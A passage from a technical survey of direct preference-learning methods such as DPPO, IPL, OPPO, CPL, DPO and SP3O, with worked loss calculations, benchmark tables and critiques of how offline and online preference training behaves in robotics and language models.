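Reward models predict preferences too, so the same term can improve them. An and colleagues added it to Preference Transformer, Kim and colleagues' (2023) method for learning a reward for each step with a transformer, and then trained the policy by implicit Q-learning. The average score rose from 48.0 to 51.8 on two pen-handling tasks and from 44.1 to 49.4 on two kitchen tasks. An and colleagues report the same mean and spread for both kitchen tasks with the added term, which may be a copying error. DPPO averaged 51.0 on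 the kitchen tasks, so most of its lead there may come from smoother predictions rather than the way it trains the policy. On the pen tasks, DPPO stayed far ahead. With CQL, another offline algorithm, the term made little difference.

Once the predictor is trained, DPPO draws pairs of segments from the unlabelled recordings, uses the predictor to label the preferred segment in each pair, and trains the policy on these labels. The paper's formula for this step reverses the labels, apparently another error.

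The labels record only which segment has a probability above 50 per cent, so predictions of 51 and 99 per cent count the same. If the loss used the predicted probability, a comparison's effect on the policy would be proportional to that probability minus the one implied by the policy's distances from the two segments. For a policy equally far from both, this gives 0.01 for the 51 per cent prediction and 0.49 for the 99 per cent one. Hard labels give 0.5 in both cases, so the 51 per cent prediction has fifty times the effect it otherwise would. Each segment appears in many pairs, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a slight, consistent bias in the predictor does not. An and colleagues say they left out the predictor's confidence because results were already strong without it. They also list a limitation, which is that DPPO does not model mistakes in the human answers.

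### Action values in place of rewards

A two-stage method learns a reward and then computes action values from it. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, point out that the calculation also works backwards. For a fixed policy, an action's value is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

For a fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function and vice versa, so learning both is redundant. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and pulling the drawer handle has an action value of 8.0 and leads to a state worth 8.0. The implied reward is 8.0 − 0.9 × 8.0 = 0.8. Letting go has an action value of 7.4 and leads to a state worth 7.33, which also implies a reward of about 0.8.

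IPL trains a Q-network so that these implied rewards explain the human choices. Writing R_Q(σ) for their sum over a segment, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(Q)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\,R_Q(\sigma^-)-R_Q(\sigma^+)}\big)\Big]+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_Q(s,a)^2\big]$$

The first term is the standard reward-model loss with r_Q in place of the learned reward, so IPL assumes that people judge segments by partial return.

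The second term, a penalty with weight κ, keeps the implied rewards small. Without it, the action values can keep growing during training, because adding a constant to every reward changes Q but not the fit to the comparisons. At γ = 0.99, for example, adding 1 to every reward in an endless task adds 100 to every action value. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty, IPL's score fell from 74 to 10 on a hopping dataset and from 58 to 14 on one where a robot arm moves a can.

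The penalty sets the zero point by pulling rewards toward 0. This choice is made for convenience and isn't based on the person's preferences, but it can change which policy is best in tasks that can end early.

The implied reward also depends on V, which should be the value under the best policy. IPL therefore alternates between fitting Q to the comparisons with V held fixed and fitting V to Q on all the recordings, labelled or not. In the main experiments, the update to V comes from implicit Q-learning. It moves V towards the Q-values of the better recorded actions by weighting errors by 0.7 when Q is above V and by 0.3 when Q is below.

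The policy learns by weighted behaviour cloning. In the locomotion tests, each recorded action was weighted by exp(3(Q − V)), so an action with an advantage of 0.5 counted about 4.5 times as much as an average one, and one with an advantage of −0.5 counted 0.22 times as much. IPL therefore never has to take a maximum over untried actions. But it builds each value estimate on the next state's estimate, so errors can still spread from state to state.

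For problems small enough to list every state and action in a table, Hejna and Sadigh prove that IPL converges to the optimal policy for the reward that best fits the comparisons under the penalty. The proof assumes that the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm converges and that the penalty covers every state and action, not just the recorded ones. A two-stage method with the same penalty would have the same target policy and use the same model of human judgement, but IPL has one fewer network to tune.

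Hejna and Sadigh also show that IPL becomes DPO when every segment is a single step with no next state, both segments start in the same state, and the objective penalises leaving a reference policy.

### Imitating a summary of preferred behaviour

OPPO (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023, *Beyond Reward*) trains a policy without rewards or action values. It builds on methods such as Decision Transformer, which train a policy to imitate all the recorded behaviour, good and bad, given the return each recording achieved. At test time, the user specifies a high return. OPPO replaces the return with z, a learned summary of the trajectory, which is a list of 8 or 16 numbers in the locomotion tests.

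An encoder network computes the summary, and a policy π(a|s,z) tries to reproduce the trajectory from it. This part uses all the recordings and no preferences. The preferences determine which summary to ask for. OPPO learns a point z\* that should lie closer to the summaries of preferred trajectories than to those of rejected ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(\lVert z^*-z^+\rVert-\lVert z^*-z^-\rVert+m,\;0\big)\Big]$$

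With a margin m of 1, the loss is 0.5 when z\* is 2.0 from the preferred summary and 2.5 from the rejected one. The loss reaches 0 once the preferred summary is closer by at least 1. Training adjusts both z\* and the encoder, so the summaries come to reflect what people care about. At test time the robot follows the policy π(a|s,z\*).

Kang and colleagues assume that people compare each trajectory with an ideal one and prefer the more similar. They liken this to regret. This assumption doesn't require a sum over steps, so OPPO could capture a preference about a whole movement that no per-step reward can express. However, OPPO assumes that a single point, z\*, can represent ideal behaviour. If there are two good ways round an obstacle, the encoder has to place both near z\*, which may then not specify which one the policy should follow.

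In the locomotion tests, the policy scored 80 on average when conditioned on z\* and 65 when conditioned on the summary of the best recorded trajectory. With the summary of the worst recorded trajectory, it still scored 50. On one hopping dataset, the summaries of the best and worst trajectories led to scores of 56 and 52, which suggests that the summary sometimes has little effect on what the policy does.

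### Scores against learned rewards

Hejna and Sadigh, like Kang and colleagues, used human comparisons that Kim and colleagues had collected for eight datasets. Four of the datasets come from simulated hopping and walking robots, and four from a robot arm that lifts a cube or moves a can. Each has 100 or 500 comparisons. The table gives mean scores, where higher is better. Every method except OPPO used implicit Q-learning to train the policy.

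| Method | Hopping and walking | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model, run by Kim and colleagues | 62 | 73 |
| Plain reward model, run by Hejna and Sadigh | 88 | 80 |
| Preference Transformer | 84 | 75 |
| IPL | 79 | 79 |
| OPPO | 96 | 89 |
| True reward | 84 | 79 |

IPL matched Preference Transformer overall with less than a tenth of its parameters. But the plain reward model did better than both once Hejna and Sadigh tuned it carefully and trained it on random sub-sections of the segments, as they did with IPL. They describe IPL as equal or better on six of the eight datasets, counting near ties, but its average was higher on only two. Most of the reward model's lead comes from one hopping dataset, where it scored 103 and IPL scored 75.

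On hopping and walking, the two rows for the plain reward model differ more from each other than IPL does from either of the reward-model methods it is compared with. Tuning and data augmentation can evidently matter more than whether a method has a reward model, so beating a poorly tuned reward model is weak evidence for a direct method.

The evidence for IPL is stronger on consistency. Its scores varied less between training runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2 for the tuned reward model. Hejna and Sadigh attribute this to the absence of reward-model errors. They also report that IPL's performance sometimes peaked early and then declined, because the implied reward keeps changing while the policy learns. IPL uses only about 20 per cent fewer parameters than the plain reward model.

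They also tested IPL and the reward model on five Meta-World tasks, with preferences computed from total reward, which matches the assumption both methods make. With 500 comparisons, IPL averaged 41 and the reward model 44. With 4,000, they averaged 63 and 60. These figures are the best points on the learning curves, so they assume training stopped at the ideal time.

OPPO's scores are the highest in the table, even higher than those obtained with the true reward. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because OPPO's policy is a transformer that takes up to 20 recent steps as input, while the other policies are small networks that take only the current state. Also, about 70 per cent of OPPO's total lead over Preference Transformer comes from two datasets, and Kang and colleagues trained OPPO only three times on each.

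The other main experiment is fairer because it compares OPPO with Decision Transformer, a similar network, trained on a learned reward. Over nine locomotion datasets, OPPO averaged 79.7, while Decision Transformer averaged 75.9 with the learned reward and 79.4 with the true reward. OPPO's lead over the learned reward came entirely from the three hopping-robot datasets. On the other six together, the learned reward did slightly better, and two of the learned reward's three hopping results varied by more than 20 points between runs. OPPO also had 50,000 computed preferences, far more than people would normally supply. With 500, its average on the hopping datasets fell from 94 to 84.

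Part of the benefit comes from using the preferences to shape the summaries. When Kang and colleagues used the preferences to adjust only z\* and not the encoder, the average score over the nine datasets dropped to 75.5, about the same as with a learned reward.

### Whether a segment predictor is a reward model

An and colleagues also used DPPO to fine-tune a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, with a predictor trained on 161,000 human comparisons of responses. For the baseline, they used the same predictor's output as the reward for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In this application, DPPO's predictor is no different from a reward model, because both score a response as a whole.

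The distinction matters more in robotics, where reinforcement learning usually needs a reward for every step. A hundred comparisons between 100-step segments cover 20,000 steps but provide at most 100 bits of information about them. A reward model has to divide each answer among the steps of both segments, and implicit Q-learning or a similar algorithm then learns action values from the estimated rewards. DPPO's predictor only has to predict preferences between whole segments. DPPO also learns no action values, so an error about one state cannot spread to the states before it.

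However, the problem of dividing credit among steps returns when the policy is trained. Suppose the predictor ranks a segment above 80 per cent of the others. Training moves the policy towards every action in that segment in 80 of 100 comparisons, and away from them in the other 20. Since a recorded step can belong to as many as 100 overlapping segments, the net effect on it depends roughly on how often those segments win overall. This effect works much like a per-step reward, except that no network stores it.

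Like reward models, preference predictors can also misjudge unfamiliar behaviour. D4RL's medium-expert datasets contain about two million steps each, and An and colleagues had 100 human comparisons for each. Those comparisons covered at most 1 per cent of the steps, so the predictor had to extrapolate to the rest.

OPPO gives an example of such an error, since distance from z\* also ranks whole trajectories. Kang and colleagues encoded an expert policy's trajectory that was not in the training data and measured its distance from z\*. On most datasets, it was closer than most recorded trajectories. On one walking dataset, however, 93 per cent of the recorded trajectories were closer to z\* than the expert's, so OPPO's measure would rank near-optimal behaviour below almost all the data. On one of the hopping datasets, the figure was 70 per cent.

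In offline training, DPPO's policy has less opportunity to exploit the predictor's errors than a policy that maximises a learned reward. The predictor evaluates only recorded segments, so the policy may imitate the wrong recordings but cannot search for new behaviour that the predictor overrates. This protection is absent in the language-model experiment, where the predictor evaluates new responses from the model being trained, so An and colleagues had to add the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. In 300 trials, human raters preferred the DPPO model's response to the original model's 69.7 per cent of the time, against 66.7 per cent for PPO, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

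## Limited data and actions the comparisons never showed

The proof that CPL finds the optimal policy assumes unlimited comparisons. Real datasets contain a few hundred or a few thousand, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two segments' scores in each comparison. Many policies produce the same differences, and some of them mostly take actions that appear in none of the comparisons.

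### Three actions, two of them compared

Hejna and colleagues use a world with one state and three actions to illustrate the problem. People compare only the first two actions, and prefer each half the time. Any policy that gives those two actions equal probability then minimises the CPL loss. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both have a loss of 0.693, even though the second takes the third action 80 per cent of the time. Further comparisons between the first two actions can't distinguish these policies.

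If people prefer the first action in every comparison, the loss can even be lower for the worse policy, because it keeps falling as the first action becomes more probable relative to the second. With α = 1, the policy (0.99, 0.01, 0) has a loss of 0.01. A policy that takes the first action once in a thousand times, the second once in ten million and the third otherwise has a loss of only 0.0001, although it hardly ever takes the action people preferred.

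The same thing happens with many states. We can list the log-probability of every action in every state. Each comparison uses only the sum of the entries for the preferred segment minus the sum for the rejected one. Any change to the list that keeps all these differences the same also keeps the loss the same. In linear algebra, the set of such changes is called the null space of the comparisons. When segments have equal length and γ = 1, one such change is to halve the probability of every recorded action. Every segment's score falls by the same amount, and the freed probability can go to actions missing from the data.

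A neural network policy treats similar states alike, so it can't change its action probabilities in each state separately. This limits which policies it can learn, but the designers don't control how. Reward-model methods also learn nothing from the comparisons about actions that were never shown. But the baseline P-IQL trains its policy by weighted behaviour cloning, which tends to keep the policy close to the data. CPL and DPPO need something extra to keep their policies close to the data.

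### Shrinking the rejected segment's term

In DPPO, An and colleagues keep the policy near the data with the factor λ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks the rejected segment's distance. Hejna and colleagues adopted this bias regulariser for CPL:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\alpha\,[\lambda S_\pi(\sigma^-)-S_\pi(\sigma^+)]\big)\Big)\Big]$$

If both scores fall by δ, the change no longer cancels. The exponent rises by α(1 − λ)δ, and so does the loss.

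In the three-action example with λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) gives the winner a log-probability of −0.693, and λ halves the loser's term to −0.347. The loss is log(1 + e^0.347), or 0.881. For (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the two terms are −2.303 and −1.151, and the loss is 1.426. The regularised loss is lowest at (0.5, 0.5, 0). However, the regularisation also slightly distorts the fit. If the first action wins three comparisons out of four, plain CPL with no probability on the third action gives the first action a probability of 0.75, while λ = 0.5 gives it about 0.77.

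Hejna and colleagues prove a general version of this tie-breaking. If a policy has the same plain loss on two comparisons, its regularised loss is lower on the one whose segments are more probable under that policy. But the proposition varies the comparison for a fixed policy, while training varies the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, so it doesn't establish that the best policy under the regularised loss stays close to the data.

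λ offers little protection in a common case, when a segment appears only as the loser. Hejna and colleagues' sparse datasets use each segment in only one comparison, so half of the segments are in this position. λ weakens the push away from a rejected segment but does not reverse it, so at any λ above 0, training lowers the probability of the actions in those segments. The loss does not determine which actions should replace those actions.

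When a segment appears in many comparisons, its wins raise its probability under the policy and its losses lower it. At λ = 0.5, the net effect is an increase if the segment wins more than a third of the time, as long as the policy predicts all of its comparisons equally well. Without λ, the segment would have to win more than half. The factor therefore keeps the policy near the data partly by making it imitate segments that people usually rejected.

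The published tests of λ are narrow. Hejna and colleagues varied it on one Meta-World task, opening a drawer. CPL generally did well at every value they tried, but they found that more tuning, particularly of λ, would have improved their reported results. An and colleagues varied it on one hopping dataset and concluded that the regulariser was crucial, though its exact strength mattered less. Neither test shows how the best value depends on the quality of the data or the number of comparisons per segment.

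### Cloning terms, reference policies and pretraining

A more direct remedy is to add behaviour cloning to the loss, with a weight w:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}-w\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big]$$

Hejna and colleagues derive this from a limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the behaviour in the data and the trained policy. The added term grows without bound as the probability of a recorded action approaches 0, so it also discourages the policy from giving near-zero probability to actions that appear only in rejected segments. Unlike λ, it pulls the policy equally towards rejected and preferred segments. They tested this variant with w = 1 but chose λ for their main method because it performed best.

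The log-ratio loss, which compares the policy with a reference policy, does not solve the problem by itself, because it still depends only on differences between log-ratios. If the reference gives the first two actions equal probability, their log-ratios are equal under each example policy, and both losses are again 0.693. Hejna and colleagues therefore also used λ in this variant, set to 0.75. The table gives the two policies' losses under each remedy, with α and the reference penalty's weight both set to 1 and (0.5, 0.5, 0) as the reference.

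| Loss | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CPL | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.881 | 1.426 |
| Cloning term, w = 1 | 1.386 | 2.996 |
| Log-ratios | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Log-ratios, λ = 0.75 | 0.693 | 0.914 |

Training can also penalise divergence from a reference policy. Assmus and colleagues compared such a penalty with clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. On two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, clipping outperformed both the penalty and no regularisation. On a third, Swimmer, the three approaches performed about equally well. Their method trains online, where the robot tries new actions and people can judge them, so the result is weak evidence about training on fixed data.

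Staying close to the data can also keep a policy from learning the best action. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this outside preference learning, in a toy problem whose best action is (0, 0) and whose 10,000 recorded actions centre on (2, 2). Policies trained with a cloning term chose actions between the two. If an action's value is its negated squared distance from (0, 0), and the penalty is its squared distance from (2, 2) with equal weight, the best trade-off is (1, 1). A preference method with a strong cloning term has the same problem when all the recordings are poor.

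Pretraining by behaviour cloning changes where training starts but not the preference loss. This can help because the loss has no gradient along a flat direction, so probabilities set by cloning tend to persist there. However, the loss doesn't prevent them from changing when training on the comparisons updates the shared network.

Hejna and colleagues pretrained the policy by cloning the same segments that they later used for preferences. When the policy received state measurements, pretraining took 200,000 of the 500,000 training steps. On Meta-World datasets of 2,500 segments, pretraining helped CPL in some cases and hurt it in others. They suggest that it helps when actions outside the data are especially harmful. It may hurt when the recorded behaviour is bad, since the policy first has to unlearn it. In the button-pressing data, for example, only 16 per cent of trajectories succeeded.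 They did not use cloning to pretrain the policy in their tests with human preferences.

### When preferred behaviour becomes less likely

DPO has a related problem that researchers have measured in language models: its loss can fall even as the preferred response becomes less likely. If training cuts the probability of a preferred response from 0.10 to 0.05 and that of a rejected one from 0.10 to 0.005, the ratio of preferred to rejected grows from 1 to 10. With β = 1 and the original model as the reference, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.095.

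Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They consider it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning. They found catastrophic cases even when training on a single prompt with one-token responses, so the effect does not require long responses or a large, contradictory dataset.

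The preferred response can lose probability even though each DPO update pushes it up and the rejected one down, because the two share a network and pushing one down can lower the other. Several groups attribute this displacement to pairs of similar responses, although they measured similarity in different ways, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes. The same paper links displacement to DPO's tendency to worsen performance on mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct, so probability lost by one has few other correct responses to go to.

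Another explanation, from Ren and Sutherland and summarised in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), is that lowering the probability of rejected responses dominates training and concentrates probability on tokens that were already the most likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO update raises a response's probability only if the response actually wins more often than the model predicts. A falling probability can therefore also be a correction of overconfidence.

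Later measurements suggest that displacement is common:

- In *DPO-Shift* (2025), the likelihoods of preferred and rejected responses both dropped sharply on test data that the model had not trained on.
- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) covers 92,900 preferred summaries and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Many had become much less likely after one pass through the data. In a random sample of ten, all ten fell steadily under DPO, which was not the case under the paper's modified loss.
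- In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), both kinds of response became less likely in a small language model, even as the gap between them widened.

*ACPO* (2026) reports that, in a model that handles images and text, the preferred response's implied reward rose briefly under DPO and then fell to about +2, while the rejected response's fell to about −25. Under the usual definition, a positive reward means that the preferred response was still more likely than under the reference policy, so DPO had reversed only part of the earlier gain.

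Adding a cloning term on the preferred responses is a common remedy here too. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, training with such a term largely avoided the decline, but the experiments included no run without it, so they can't show how much it helped.

The evidence for robots is mostly theoretical. *FlowPRO* (2026), which trains large models that turn images and instructions into movements, warns that DPO can make both preferred and rejected robot actions less probable. To counter this, it adds a penalty from an earlier language-model method, tied to an imaginary response that stands for all the actions missing from the data. Hejna et al. and An et al. report success rates and returns, but not whether preferred segments became more or less probable during training.

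This could happen with the kind of policy used for CPL on Meta-World. Suppose that in one state people preferred a sideways movement of 0.2 to no movement, and that the policy's central action is μ. The two scores are −(μ − 0.2)² and −μ², so their difference is 0.4μ − 0.04. Because this difference grows with μ, plain CPL pushes the movement towards its limit of 1. At that limit the preferred movement scores −0.64, compared with −0.01 under a cloned policy at μ = 0.1. In a language model, the lost probability can move to any other token, but a single Gaussian can only move its centre, which here overshoots the preferred action.

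With λ = 0.5, the overshoot stops at μ = 0.4, where the preferred movement's score is −0.04, still lower than under the cloned policy. DPPO uses plain distance instead of squared distance. For any λ between 0 and 1, its best action for this comparison is exactly 0.2. This is an advantage of DPPO's distance measure when a few comparisons dominate a region of the data, but the difference may be smaller with many conflicting comparisons.

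Policies that learn their own width have another problem. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) proves that the worst-case gradient of a log-probability preference loss grows without limit as the policy's variance shrinks. Because the log-probability divides squared distance by the variance, halving the width makes the same error count four times as much. The paper's method avoids this by applying preferences to the policy's central action, an approach similar to DPPO's. Hejna and colleagues fixed the width on Meta-World but let the policy learn it in their tests with human preferences.

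### What more comparisons can and cannot add

Comparing each segment more often is one way to get more out of a fixed set of recordings. Hejna and colleagues kept 5,000 segments and increased the number of comparisons per segment. CPL improved on every Meta-World task except plate sliding. P-IQL benefited less and sometimes got worse, apparently because its reward model no longer fitted the preferences. On the door-opening task, the reward model's loss rose from near 0 with two comparisons per segment to about 0.16 with 16. The researchers had tuned all the methods at two comparisons per segment, so retuning might have helped P-IQL.

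Extra comparisons average out noisy answers and show how each segment ranks against many others. They also leave fewer segments that appear only as losers, which lets λ have more effect. But the independent information they can provide is limited. Comparing all 5,000 segments with each other would take about 12.5 million answers. Even with noise-free scores, those answers would determine at most 4,999 independent differences, because each segment's score relative to one fixed segment determines all the other differences. The segments contain 320,000 steps, so even with complete comparisons, the network determines most of how credit is divided among steps. The comparisons also provide no direct evidence about actions absent from every segment.

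The same limit applies to episode length. In *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026), an agent retrieves the documents needed to decide insurance approvals. The training episodes had 3 to 8 steps, but the tests ran for up to 20, and DPO on whole episodes failed to extrapolate to the longer ones. More comparisons between the same short episodes would still have contained no examples of good choices after the eighth step. The developers switched to preferences between individual retrieval steps.

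Collecting new trajectories can add behaviour that is missing from the old ones, which relabelling cannot do. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *PrefPI* that if a robot's first recordings never contain the desired behaviour, a single round of preference training has no direct example of it. In their method, the robot produces new trajectories in each round, the user selects the best, and training steers the next round towards them. On a real robot arm, three rounds of 50 trajectories raised the height at which it carried an object from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres. In their simulated comparison with other methods, including DPO, every method received fresh feedback in each round, so the comparison does not measure how much a single round would have achieved.

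## Training online from new segment comparisons

A policy trained on a fixed set of comparisons will eventually reach states that the set does not contain. Suppose every clip shows the robot arm approaching the drawer from the front, but the trained arm moves faster, overshoots and ends up beside the handle. No comparison includes that position, so the CPL loss doesn't depend on what the policy does there, and training longer on the same clips can't correct its mistakes. If the arm acts with its new policy and people compare clips of the results, some clips will show the gripper beside the handle, and the next update can favour the recoveries that people prefer.

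*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates two causes of this mismatch. The recordings may come from a different policy, and the gap then widens as training changes the policy. Cloning the recordings before training closes only the initial gap. *SAIL* (2026) describes the same growing mismatch in image generators.

Reward models fitted to old behaviour have the same problem, so Christiano and colleagues collected new comparisons during training. Direct methods need new comparisons just as much, but they have no reward model to reuse between batches.

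### Online DPO

The simplest online method keeps the DPO loss and changes the data. At each step, the current model writes two responses to a prompt, a judge picks one, and the model is updated on that choice using the loss. Guo and colleagues considered human judges too expensive for this, so they used a large language model to judge the responses of a much smaller one.

Human raters preferred the online model's summaries of forum posts in 64 per cent of comparisons and those of a model trained with ordinary offline DPO in 8 per cent, with ties in the rest. The offline model started to overfit after about 3,500 steps, while the online model kept improving. However, the offline model learned from human labels and the online one from the large model's labels, so fresh data may not explain the whole difference.

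For robots, collecting new comparisons does not remove the other limits of the DPO loss. If people judge segments by return, the loss still requires both segments to start in the same state and the environment to be deterministic.

### Policy gradients from comparisons

Two other methods use comparisons to estimate the policy gradient. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, or P3O, by Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), keeps the usual formula but changes the baseline. Most algorithms use the policy's average reward, which they train a value network to estimate. P3O uses the reward of a second response to the same prompt instead:

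$$\nabla_\theta J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)}\Big]$$

P3O uses only the difference in reward, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the update. The update for a pair has the same direction as in DPO, but DPO weights the pair by how badly the policy predicts the choice, while P3O weights it by the reward gap. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the rewards came from a trained reward model, so P3O originally removed only the value network.

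Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, do not differentiate the policy. Their algorithm adds a small random change to all the policy's parameters and runs the old and changed versions, and people vote on which trajectories are better. If the changed version wins on average, the parameters move in the direction of the change, and if it loses, they move the opposite way. This works when outcomes depend on chance, but each update tests only one direction, and the gradient estimate multiplies any error in the votes by the number of parameters.

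The method was tested on a five-by-five grid where every move had a 40 per cent chance of being reversed. For each update, 1,000 simulated people voted on each of 1,000 pairs. The final policy earned 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a reward model with PPO, 1.71 for online DPO and −4.13 for offline DPO (each ±0.09). The lead over the reward model is small for a method that used a million votes per update, and the ±0.09 appears to reflect repeated tests of the final policies rather than repeated training.

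### From votes to an update in SP3O

SP3O, short for segment pairwise proximal policy optimization, extends P3O to segments that may start in different states. Assmus and colleagues repeat the following steps:

1. Run the current policy, here called π_old, to get a batch of trajectories.
2. Cut them into non-overlapping segments of L steps and pair the segments at random.
3. Ask for M votes on each pair and convert the share of votes p̂ for the first segment into an estimated difference in score.
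4. Update the policy several times on these pairs, then discard them and start again.

The third step runs the logistic preference formula backwards:

$$D=\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

If 35 of 50 people prefer the first segment, p̂ is 0.7 and D is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. If the vote is 25 to 25, D is 0 and the pair has no effect. D estimates the difference between the two segments' SP3O scores, described earlier, which include the rewards people expect after the segment ends.

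If all 50 people agree, p̂ is 1 and D is infinite. This will happen often. When each person has a 99 per cent chance of picking the better segment, 50 votes are unanimous about 61 per cent of the time. Assmus and colleagues do not say how they handle such votes, although they rescale D to a standard deviation of 1 across the batch, which is impossible if any value is infinite. Zhang and Ying move vote shares that are too close to 0 or 1 back to a fixed limit. This keeps D finite, but its value for a unanimous vote then depends on the limit. In a 20-step task, the limit in their theory gives a unanimous vote D = 20, while a vote of 49 to 1 gives D = 3.9. Most human datasets have only one vote per pair, so every vote is unanimous and the formula cannot measure the size of the gap.

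The policy changes during the fourth step, but the segments still come from π_old. SP3O corrects for this with the ratio of new to old probability for each recorded action:

$$u_k(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_k|s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k|s_k)}$$

An action that the new policy takes 1.1 times as often should count 1.1 times as much. The ratios multiply over a segment, and the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\min\Big(D\prod_{k=1}^{L}u_k^1(\theta)\,u_k^2(\theta'),\;\;D\prod_{k=1}^{L}\text{clip}\big(u_k^1(\theta)\big)\,\text{clip}\big(u_k^2(\theta')\big)\Big)$$

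where the superscripts mark the two segments, θ′ stands for the parameters before the latest update, and clip limits each ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. Only the first segment's ratios depend on θ, so SP3O also uses every pair in reverse order, with −D in place of D.

Suppose the segments have two steps each, the vote is 35 to 15, and the ratios are 1.1 and 1.3 in the first segment and 1.0 and 0.9 in the second. Without clipping, the product of the four ratios is 1.287 and the term is 1.090. Clipping lowers the 1.3 to 1.2, which reduces the term to 1.007. The minimum is the clipped term, so this pair can still raise the probability of the first segment's first action but no longer that of its second.

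At the start of each batch, all ratios are 1, and the update raises the log-probabilities of the first segment's actions and lowers those of the second segment's, both in proportion to D. For a given pair, CPL with γ = 1 moves the policy in the same direction, but it gives the pair less weight once the policy predicts the choice. SP3O keeps moving the policy until clipping stops it or a new batch starts.

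Clipping applies to the ratio at each step, not to the product over a whole segment. A ratio of 1.2 at every step gives a product of about 2.5 over 5 steps and about 9,100 over 50, so a few pairs of long segments could dominate an update.

### When the gradient is correct

Assmus and colleagues prove that short segments can give the policy gradient for the whole task. Let J_seg be the expected score of a segment when its last action earns that action's full value under π_old. Then

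$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^L}\,\nabla_\theta J_{\text{seg}}(\pi_\theta)\qquad\text{if }\pi_{\text{old}}=\pi_\theta$$

The factor in front, about 5.5 for 20-step segments at γ = 0.99, changes the size of the gradient step but not its direction. The result would fail without the value of the last action, because actions near the end of a segment would get credit for only a few of the rewards they lead to. The theorem also holds when the policy is compared with any fixed second policy, since subtracting that policy's score does not affect the gradient.

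The condition holds only until the policy first changes. In the robot experiments, training made five passes over each batch, so the later updates relied on the ratios and clipping to stay approximately correct. The theorem also requires segments from later in a trajectory to appear less often, in line with the discount factor. Assmus and colleagues instead sampled segments uniformly, because they measured total reward without discounting.

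Different starting states do not bias this gradient, although they cause problems for offline methods. A segment that starts with the gripper on the handle will usually beat one that starts across the table, and SP3O will then make its actions more probable even if they were clumsy. But how promising the start is does not depend on which action the policy takes next. Over many fresh pairs, all the actions available from that start therefore get the same credit for it, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. This credit may not cancel in clips recorded from another policy. Even with fresh pairs, the cancellation takes many of them, so differences between starting states add noise in a small batch.

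### Choosing the segment length

For a fixed number of steps shown to people, shorter segments mean more comparisons, but people then have to guess more of what comes next. Assmus and colleagues express this as a bound on the error in the policy's estimated value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no larger than

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}}+\gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

where N is the number of steps shown and ν is the most by which people misjudge the future return. The first term grows with L because fewer segments fit into N steps. The second shrinks because discounting reduces the weight of the guess. The table uses γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05, N = 90,000 and ν = 20, in a task where returns lie between 0 and 100.

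| Segment length | Error from few segments | Error from misjudging the future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 16.5 | 19.4 |
| 200 | 9.1 | 2.7 | 11.8 |
| 1,000 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 20.2 |

Very short segments are bad only if people judge the future poorly. With ν = 5, the bound is lowest for segments of a single step. The bound assumes that segments are independent and omits the probability ratios, which are another reason to avoid long segments.

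To test the trade-off, Assmus and colleagues trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, with segments of 5 to 40 steps and six different values of N, using 4,000 random seeds. The best segment length increased with N, as the bound predicts. The need for so many seeds suggests that segment length made little difference compared with the variation between runs.

The experiment supports the pattern better than it supports the explanation. The simulated rater knew the rewards that the robot earned after the segment in the same run. Adding these to the rewards inside the segment gives the return from the segment's first step onwards, which covers the same period whatever the segment's length. Longer segments therefore did not give this rater better information about the future, so something else must have favoured them when N was large.

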